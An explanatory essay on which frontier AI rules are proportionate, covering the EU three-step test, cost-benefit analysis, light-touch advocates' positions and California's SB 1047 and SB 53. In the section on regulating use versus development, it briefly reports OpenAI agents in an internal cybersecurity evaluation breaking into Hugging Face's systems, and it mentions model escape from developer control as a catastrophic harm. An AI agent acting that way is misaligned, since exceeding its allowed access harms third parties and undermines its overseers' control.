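# Proportionate regulation of frontier AI: which measures are justified, and what light-touch advocates oppose

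## What does it mean for a rule on frontier AI to be proportionate?

Frontier AI regulation consists of existing and proposed laws for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. A rule is proportionate if it helps address a risk, burdens people no more than it must to do so, and does not clearly do more harm than good. Proportionality is a binding legal standard in the European Union. It has no such general force in the United States, where people mostly use the word for the looser idea that the weight of a rule should match the size of the danger.

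Hardly anyone objects to the word "proportionate". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and more than two dozen other governments promised to consider a "proportionate" approach when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023. Those governments have since passed very different AI laws, or none, so the agreement settled little. The disputes are about whether a particular duty or power is proportionate.

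### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model that takes large amounts of data and computation to produce and can serve many purposes, from writing code to analysing scientific data. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and all three developers have since released newer models. Because frontier models are replaced so quickly, lawmakers usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

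The disputed rules mostly address catastrophic risk. In recent US laws and bills, that roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires that the harm come from one of three causes: a model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", and sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

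Many familiar harms from AI fall outside these definitions. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorted harms by the strength of the evidence as of mid-2025. They found clear and established evidence for harms such as scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations. They called the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing, and reported that experts' predictions of when societal-scale harm might occur ranged from a few months to decades away. Catastrophic-risk rules deal mainly with this second group. Such a rule imposes compliance costs as soon as it takes effect, and its benefit is a lower chance of an event whose likelihood experts dispute.

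### The available measures

Governments can pick from roughly eight measures, and can combine them. From the lightest to the heaviest:

- Existing law only: the legislature adds nothing, and courts and agencies apply the ordinary law of negligence, fraud, product safety and computer crime to AI.
- Disclosure: developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents to the government.
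- Mandatory testing: developers must check their models for dangerous capabilities, to a standard that a law or regulator sets.
- Outside audit: a body independent of the developer examines whether its precautions are adequate and whether it follows them.
- Liability: a statute makes developers pay for harm on terms that favour victims more than ordinary negligence law does.
- Emergency orders: a public authority may temporarily suspend or restrict a model that a developer has already built or released.
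- Licensing: a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves it.
- A pause: nobody may train or release models beyond some limit, whatever precautions they take, until a date passes or a condition holds.

The order is approximate. Unlimited liability could cost a developer far more than a licence granted within a week. Liability also works differently from most measures on the list, because the developer pays damages only after harm has happened, though it may well spend money on precautions and insurance beforehand.

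Bommasani and colleagues call regulation proportionate when an actor's obligations are commensurate with the associated risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and the burden does not curb innovation. This definition sets a goal but includes no procedure for deciding whether, for example, an audit is commensurate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, whereas EU law does have a procedure.

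### The three-step test in EU law

The treaty basis for proportionality in the EU is Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, in *Title I Common Provisions*. It states that the Union's actions "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Under a protocol in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, those who draft EU laws also have a duty to accompany each draft with a detailed statement that lets others appraise its proportionality, including some assessment of its financial impact.

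Judges and scholars have divided proportionality into three steps. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out these steps for AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of the group work at the European Commission's AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

1. Suitability. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, consistently and systematically, and reach some minimum level of effectiveness.
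2. Necessity. No less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
3. Balance. The burden of the measure must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

A measure fails the necessity step only if a less burdensome alternative would work equally well. Someone who opposes a measure as unnecessary therefore has to show that the alternative would be as effective.

Lawyers differ in how they word the balance step. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, defines it as a requirement that the benefit exceed the harm. A rule whose benefit only equals its harm fails that test. It passes the version that Mougan and colleagues give, as does a rule whose harm somewhat exceeds its benefit. Their version is closer to how EU courts treat EU legislation.

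The leading case is *Regina v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa* after one of the claimants. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had banned certain hormones in livestock farming, although national authorities disagreed about how dangerous the substances were. The Court of Justice confirmed that a ban must be appropriate, necessary and the least onerous of the appropriate options, with disadvantages in proportion to its aims. But because farm policy involved political responsibility, the Court would overturn a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", and it upheld the ban. In another judgment of the same period, the Court applied the same conditions to rules that impose financial burdens on businesses, as most frontier AI measures would.

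A recent case is closer to AI regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. They must assess systemic risks, pay for an independent audit, open some data to researchers and publish transparency reports. Amazon challenged its designation with arguments that match the first two steps. It argued that marketplaces do not cause these risks, so the duties are not suited to reducing them, and that lawmakers had less restrictive options. The General Court of the European Union agreed in *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) that duties which may bring significant costs interfere with the freedom to conduct a business. The EU therefore had to justify the duties, but Amazon still lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *DSA* (2025), the legislature had broad discretion and had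 made no "manifest error" in treating very large marketplaces as a possible source of systemic risk. SpaceDaily reported that Amazon intended to appeal.

Regulators have similar discretion when they apply a law to technical questions. Mougan and colleagues cite cases going back to 1991 in which the Court left complex technical assessments largely to the responsible authority, reasoning that judges could not redo them better in hindsight. If a frontier developer challenged a testing demand under the AI Act, judges would probably defer to the regulator in the same way.

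Critics think the deference goes too far. Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an encyclopedia entry, records a complaint dating from the 1990s that the Court neglects the balance step and so protects individual rights too weakly. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) finds that judges are also more lenient with the EU than with member states. They usually ask only whether the EU's own acts are manifestly disproportionate, but hold member states to the least restrictive means. According to a speech from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, Court of Justice president Koen Lenaerts has defended a division of labour in which the Court looks for manifest errors and a policymaking body makes an assessment of a different scope. A rule can therefore be upheld in court and still be a poor choice, so the three steps are more useful to lawmakers and their critics as a way to argue about a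 measure before it passes.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature worries about theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. The legislature is considering two proposals. One would require developers to report a theft to the government within three days. The other would bar developers from starting a large training run until an agency had inspected their security and granted a permit.

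If the reporting duty is meant to allow a fast response to thefts, it is suitable as long as an agency has the staff to act on a report by warning likely targets or tracing the stolen copy. Voluntary reporting would be lighter, but it is not equally effective because a company that fears embarrassment may keep quiet. A confidential report would help the agency as much as a public one and expose the company less, so the duty meets the necessity test only if it requires no more than a confidential report. The balancing test is easy to meet because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out about incident reporting generally, a company bears the cost of a report only when something has gone wrong.

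The permit serves the same aim poorly. It might make thefts rarer, but it does little to speed up the response to a theft. The reporting duty speeds up the response with a fraction of the burden.

The comparison changes if the aim is to prevent theft. A report that arrives after the weights have been stolen prevents very little, so the reporting duty is no longer an equally effective alternative and doesn't make the permit unnecessary. The alternative to compare is now something like a binding security standard with spot inspections, which would let training go ahead without waiting for a permit. If inspectors could enforce that standard just as well, the permit is unnecessary. If they could not, perhaps because a developer can hide weak security until the day of the theft, the next step is balance, which asks how much delay a given reduction in thefts justifies.

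Whether a measure seems proportionate depends largely on the aim chosen for it. A broad aim, such as "keep AI safe", makes almost any heavy measure look necessary because no light one achieves it, while a narrow aim makes almost any heavy measure look excessive. People who disagree about whether a permit is proportionate may actually disagree about what the permit is for.

Weak rules can fail the test too. A duty to report thefts imposes little burden, but if nobody at the agency reads the reports, it has no effect on the risk and fails on suitability. So does a permit that an office grants on the basis of a form alone. Failing on suitability does not show that the legislature must pass something stronger. It can repair the rule or drop it, and that choice requires a judgment about the risk that cannot be derived from the test.

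### Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

American regulators instead weigh costs against benefits. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, and generally prefer the option with the largest net benefit. The order does not bind Congress or state legislatures, which write most frontier AI bills. People use cost-benefit analysis to argue about those bills, but the law rarely requires it.

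For a rule against a rare disaster the core of the calculation is simple:

net benefit = (reduction in the probability of the disaster × size of the loss) − cost of the rule

Suppose the training permit costs the industry $500 million a year in delay and paperwork, and a theft would cause $10 billion in damage. The permit breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a theft by five percentage points. If the damage would be $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough. These figures are invented, but for real catastrophic risks, too, whether a rule is worth its cost depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well.

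The precautionary principle is a response to that problem. Its moderate form holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to pursue the risky activity. Mougan and colleagues treat both the precautionary principle and proportionality as binding on EU administration. They reconcile the two by giving considerable weight in the balance step to reaching adequate confidence about a risk.

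Rules that demand precaution regardless of cost are hard to apply, as *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) showed from the history of medical devices. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act would have required providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". European rules on medical devices used the same phrase, which the Commission had interpreted as ruling out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they could not tell where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but put the analysis in a separate document. The final AI Act requires risk reduction "as far as technically feasible", which is softer but still does not mention cost.

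The three methods often give the same result. A permit that reduces no risk would fail all three, and one that a cheaper measure could match would fail both the EU test and cost-benefit analysis. Their results differ when the heavier measure is more effective and much more expensive. Suppose the theft-reporting duty costs $1 million a year and cuts expected losses by $50 million, while the permit costs $500 million and cuts them by $520 million. A cost-benefit analyst picks the reporting duty, whose net benefit is $49 million, compared with $20 million for the permit. Under the EU test, a legislature that aims to prevent losses could lawfully choose the permit, because the less effective reporting duty does not make the permit unnecessary and a burden slightly below the benefit is not a clear imbalance.

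If nobody can credibly estimate the reduction in losses, the analyst has only a range of guesses, and the permit may pass at one end of the range and fail at the other. An advocate of precaution would accept the permit anyway if the possible loss is grave and irreversible. The EU test partly accommodates this view, because judges allow lawmakers to act on disputed evidence, as they did in the hormone case. But unlike a strong precautionary principle, the test treats a permit as disproportionate if a security standard would protect the weights equally well, however bad the feared outcome.

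## Is opposing a bill the same as opposing regulation?

Opposing a bill is not always the same as opposing regulation. Some people who fought a particular frontier AI bill have supported other binding rules for the same companies, while others have opposed nearly every new rule proposed. Both groups call themselves "light-touch", meaning that they prefer existing law, narrow duties and remedies after the fact to broad duties or approval requirements imposed in advance. Readers can usually tell the two groups apart by the alternatives each one proposes.

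Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, opposes some forms of AI regulation and supports others. It is "simply untenable to pretend as though all AI regulation is equally bad", he wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a spring 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, published the same spring, Ball argued against nationalising AI companies and against a licensing body like the US Food and Drug Administration, but he also thought laissez-faire was unlikely to work. He wanted a national disclosure standard, federal testing for national-security risks, and private organisations to inspect the biggest developers.

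Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommended "narrowly targeted, restrained legislation" to the incoming Congress in November 2026. His colleague Jennifer Huddleston has long argued that lawmakers should check whether existing law covers a harm before writing a new law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a more limited programme to a House subcommittee. He asked for flexible standards negotiated by industry and other interested parties, reliance on agencies' existing powers, preemption of state AI laws, and a "green light" for entrepreneurs, none of which is a new duty for developers.

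People who want more regulation also ask for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that rules should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". That is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test in EU law, and few light-touch advocates would object to it.

### The grounds they give

The most common argument is that existing law is enough. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer listed the law on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and product defects, along with common-law remedies. He pointed out that the heads of four enforcement agencies under President Biden had affirmed their authority over automated systems. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, adds that fraud statutes already cover deception by AI.

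Relying on existing law works well when someone uses AI to commit a familiar wrong, such as a scam. Ball does not think it works for catastrophes. He wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and tort liability often handle such risks badly, and that deliberate regulation is often necessary. Not everyone who points to existing law wants less government. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, says that product liability and tort law already bind AI companies because she wants officials to enforce those laws against them.

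Other critics worry about vague duties and the discretion they give officials. Londoño wants any threshold for government action to be as clear-cut as possible, because ambiguity would let an administration punish a company it dislikes. He is partly concerned about free speech, since people use the same models for research and political campaigns. Thierer prefers standards that evolve with the technology. The two preferences are compatible if technical guidance can change while the government's power stays fixed, but a legislature has to decide what belongs in guidance and what belongs in the law.

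The complaint about discretion became more pressing in 2026. Ball's June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, describes how the Trump administration set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and apparently had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. He calls this a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Thierer has complained about the same process, according to the commentator James Pethokoukis, quoted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*.

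People who object to officials' discretion may want a statute for that very reason. Ball compares AI companies with the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used its existing powers against the industry. Although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI, developers still ended up asking officials for permission.

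Critics also say that rules hurt small companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Thierer quoted the line "Paperwork favors the powerful" to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Pethokoukis similarly calls the opaque federal review dicey for a wealthy company and impossible for an open-model start-up. Lawmakers can often meet this objection with an exemption. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI development spending, according to the newsletter essay *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Its author still fears that a shortage of approved auditors would hold back new companies as they grow.

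*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive said, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. His argument therefore counts against heavy rules for ordinary misuse but is compatible with rules on catastrophic risk. *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* (Kanchwala) quotes Altman as seeing "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. Anthropic replied that its proposals cover only frontier models, so some of the difference may arise because the two companies are talking about different rules.

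### Should the law regulate use or development?

In 2024, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, gave the best-known version of the argument that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its safety depends on the application. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, have made similar arguments.

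There is a reasonable case for regulating how people use AI models rather than how companies develop them. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of what people will do with it, while someone who uses it to commit fraud knows what they are doing. A rule against fraud doesn't burden honest users, but a rule on development makes the model more expensive for all of them. The same capability is also often both dangerous and useful. Mythos can help an attacker find a flaw in a bank's software, or help the bank find and fix it.

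A ban on making or sharing fake intimate images may protect people about as well as a duty on model developers, while burdening everyone else less. If so, the duty on developers would fail the necessity test. This argument is much harder to make for a biological attack. Someone prepared to kill thousands of people may not care about a further criminal penalty, and a court cannot undo the deaths. The developer may be the only party who could have prevented the attack cheaply, for example by testing the model and blocking certain requests.

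Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A legislature could treat OpenAI itself as the user and regulate its conduct, but a rule on how a developer runs its own experiments is hard to distinguish from a rule on development. Londoño, who is skeptical of broad regulation, thinks current tort law probably cannot deal with harms from such internal agents.

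Ng's motor analogy is imperfect, since a manufacturer can face safety rules for a component as well as for the finished machine. The analogy is strongest against a rule that makes a developer responsible for every use of a model, and weaker against a duty to secure the model's weights or check for a few capabilities that could kill many people.

Someone who sincerely wants to regulate how AI is used should support at least some rules on harmful uses, but not everyone on the light-touch side does. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, says that Republican bills in Congress tend to target the technology and Democratic ones its misuse, and criticises both. It objects to a demand that deepfakes be removed and to a ban on AI companions for minors, as well as to a bill that would make developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department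 before deployment. Objecting to both kinds of rule is fairly close to opposing new AI regulation as such.

Thierer also comes close to opposing regulation in general, at least for rules specific to AI. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he argued for a moratorium to stop what he regarded as premature regulation, though existing law would still apply. He and Nicholas Thielman attacked a proposed ban on superintelligence in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), but that is little evidence of his general position, because many people who support disclosure or audits would also oppose such a ban.

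### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 is a good case for comparing these arguments, because many of the critics responded to the same bill. Its author was Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. In its final form, from August 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to:

- protect a model against theft, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled;
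- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted version;
- assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

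The bill also protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. Its largest penalties, 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, applied only if the violation had caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill did not require developers to get an agency's approval to train or release a model.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had happened. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for both provisions to be removed, and proposed that a company's liability after a disaster should depend partly on the quality of its precautions. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic dropped most of its opposition. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely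 outweighed its costs.

### What the opponents attacked

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li focused on open models. They feared that developers would be held responsible for what others did with modified copies, and would stop releasing weights. Li also warned that the shutdown requirement would hurt open-source work. Supporters replied that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computation to modify a model would become the developer responsible for it.

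The reply addresses the shutdown duty better than the broader worry. Someone can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent that. Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, so they would have had to predict the misuse beforehand. Whether that burden is excessive depends on how dangerous the model is. If it could help an amateur start an epidemic, the inability to recall it is a reason to be cautious about publishing it at all.

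Ng objected to the bill's target and also argued that it was too vague for developers to know in advance which capabilities or precautions a court would consider reasonable. Yet "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, which light-touch advocates often recommend as the alternative to new legislation. His complaint is stronger against the duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a developer had to judge that risk before release, with no injury to examine and few precedents.

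OpenAI's objection was mostly about who should write the rules. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that frontier AI needed federal rules, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would, and he said the bill would require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, which they had already promised to do.

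The bill's supporters called it light-touch too. AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig described it as "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risk. They stressed that it required no licensing, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not impose strict liability, under which a developer would pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. They were comparing the bill with licensing, while its opponents were comparing it with existing law, which imposed none of the bill's requirements.

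### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their risks were developing.

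Newsom objected partly that the bill did too little. His complaint that it missed small models would not have reassured a start-up that feared the bill would reach it too easily. He also rejected some of the opponents' arguments, writing that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and disagreeing with those who thought the state had no role in addressing national security risks. His veto therefore did not endorse the view that only Congress should regulate.

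Newsom asked Li and other academics to help develop an alternative. Their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It does not require them to undergo annual audits or be able to shut their models down, and it does not ban them from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

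| Critic or company | What it wanted in place of the original SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An amended bill with penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Endorsed it before the legislature's final vote |
| OpenAI | Federal rules | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments instead |
| Meta | Rules on applications, as LeCun argued | Called it a positive step |
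| Andreessen Horowitz | Rules on harmful uses | Welcomed some provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated development |
| Ball | Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Praised its drafters' restraint; later proposed a national version |

Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In October 2024, weeks after SB 1047 was vetoed, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than Ball is, jointly proposed transparency measures that included safety disclosures and whistleblower protection. SB 53 contains versions of both.

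Meta's warmer response is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. SB 53 left out the provisions that Meta had said would endanger open models, so the company's 2024 objections may have been sincere. Meta may also have accepted SB 53 because the law required little that large developers weren't already doing. Andreessen Horowitz was at least consistent, since SB 53 regulates developers and the firm had said all along that regulation should target users.

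### What light-touch writers propose now

Ball's views have changed considerably. In a 2025 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he called himself a regulation sceptic and worried that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement. He said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In February 2026, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he noted that frontier models had no safety or security standards. He still opposed imposing any "at this time", mainly because he doubted that policymakers could design them well.

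By June, he had proposed in *What Should Be Done* that Congress turn the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal law. Private auditors licensed by the government would then check whether each large developer follows its own safety framework and how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. Congress could make certification compulsory, give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or bar agencies from buying from uncertified ones. The duties would apply to the company as a whole instead of to each model.

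Ball conceded that such auditors would at first hold a company only to rules it had written itself. But he argued that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors could help improve the standards after a few years of experience. He also criticised officials and their allies who had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than AI catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had blamed the government's sudden intervention on people who warned about the risks, but Ball thought the models themselves had caused it.

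Ball has disclosed a personal interest. In *That Untravell'd World* he announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a policy team, reporting to Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047. He wrote the June essay after accepting the job. But he says he had been developing the idea of private auditors for 18 months, and the proposal would bind his new employer.

Londoño's programme gives the executive less power and relies less on supervision. He would let a government shut down a model only above an explicit threshold for catastrophic risk, and only with a judge's approval. He praises a draft bill from Anthropic for defining this risk clearly. Its definition uses much the same casualty and damage figures as other recent US bills. He also suggests clarifying how tort law applies to AI agents, and wants a federal law to override state rules, at least those on AI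 development.

So light-touch advocates hold at least three different positions. Ball would have inspectors inside the largest companies before anything goes wrong, Londoño would mostly wait for an imminent danger or an injury, and Thierer's programme has neither. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), an article on the White House's legislative framework, praises a version closer to Thierer's, "focused on harms rather than speculative risks".

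### Is the distinction a tactic?

Sceptics say that companies praise regulation in general and then find something wrong with every actual bill. OpenAI's record partly supports this. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'* (2023) reported that a month later he was still pushing for more regulation, while arguing that the technology's benefits outweighed its downsides. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was less strict than licensing. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

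Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. He attributed its failure to do so to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things. This explains why he wants a federal law, but not why states shouldn't act in the meantime. In Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview*, an interviewer pressed him on a similar point. She had worked with victims of sexually explicit deepfakes whose only recourse was state law. Altman replied that he and the interviewer disagreed.

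Columnist Michael Hiltzik argues more broadly in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) that AI companies accept regulation as long as they have designed it. He cites the accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but no government oversight. He also cites OpenAI's proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, the main regulator of frontier AI. Hiltzik fears that industry would capture it. Ball reported in June that most of the center's staff were under a stop-work order, which would also make it a weak regulator.

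Hiltzik's best comparison is with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive, who in 2022 asked Congress to put his industry under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. He was asking for real regulation, but by an agency with little money and a heavy workload rather than by the better-funded and more sceptical Securities and Exchange Commission.

One reply is that motives don't settle whether an argument is right. The duty to withhold a model could have been too vague even if the people who complained about it were self-interested. A company can also sincerely support regulation out of self-interest. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that the large Chicago meatpackers had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it. The newsletter uses the story to warn that big AI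 companies want rules to burden their rivals, but the packers did want inspectors.

Motives matter more when a critic offers a promise instead of an argument, such as "we would support a better bill". A legislator can test that promise by asking whether the critic has named a binding measure and supports it when someone proposes it. Ball meets this test on disclosure. Anthropic meets it on both California bills, though on the first only after amendments. OpenAI did badly on it in 2024, when it asked for federal rules while Congress had no comparable bill close to passage. It has done better since. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News, and its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

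Andreessen Horowitz has a mixed record. In December 2025 it proposed a national transparency standard for AI models, but it also helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Thierer never promised to support a new duty for frontier developers, so the check does not show him to be inconsistent. He is better read as an open opponent of most such duties, and any reply to him has to address whether existing law is enough.

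The check has limits, because a critic may sincerely dislike every bill on offer, and a company may back a weak measure to head off a stronger one. Londoño says openly that he is glad the political balance will block heavy-handed proposals, and that this leaves room for a narrower law. Readers can also ask whether the measure a critic supports would change anything the critic does, and whether the critic attaches a condition that the bill is unlikely to meet. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), which discusses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londoño wrote that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry only if it preempts state law. If Congress offers the narrow threshold and judicial approval he asks for but leaves the states free to go further, he will have to choose between supporting that law and holding out for preemption.

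## How much evidence of danger should a rule require?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for regulation based on empirical evidence. No AI model had yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill described. California would have had to wait for the first disaster before passing any law on catastrophic risk if only past harm counted as evidence, but it could have acted at once if a forecast or a laboratory test also counted. Much of the dispute about advance rules, which impose duties before any harm has happened, is about where to set the standard between those two points.

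### The case for waiting

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations first had to change how they worked. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly engineers could learn from driving on real roads. If AI spreads like this, institutions will have time to respond to most of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

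*AI as Normal Technology*, as summarized by Austin ML Journal Club (2025), also argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are a poor basis for policy. An insurer can price fire cover from records of past fires, but these probabilities have no such foundation. If this is right, nobody can justify a licensing law by citing a 5% chance of disaster, or dismiss one by calling the chance negligible, since that is also an estimate.

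In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, when it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or when officials impose it by emergency decree. They see transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who expect AI to be far more dangerous than they do.

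To deal with catastrophic misuse, some light-touch advocates prefer building resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws before criminals do.

Under the EU test, resilience makes a restriction on developers unnecessary only if it would work as well as the restriction and somebody pays for it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in resilience and is bad at the coordination it requires. A legislator who rejects a restriction because hospitals could defend themselves should therefore check whether the hospitals can pay for those defenses.

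### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what people could do with existing tools. If a search engine and a textbook offer the same help as a chatbot, a rule that stops the chatbot from giving that help protects nobody. In 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

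The argument is especially strong for open models, because a limit on publishing weights takes the model away from researchers and small companies as well as criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so holding back one model gains little time. They also point to programs that automatically search software for flaws, which have outperformed unaided experts for years. Anyone can download these programs, and they became a standard tool for defenders. Even so, a few months can matter if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays might help in that way.

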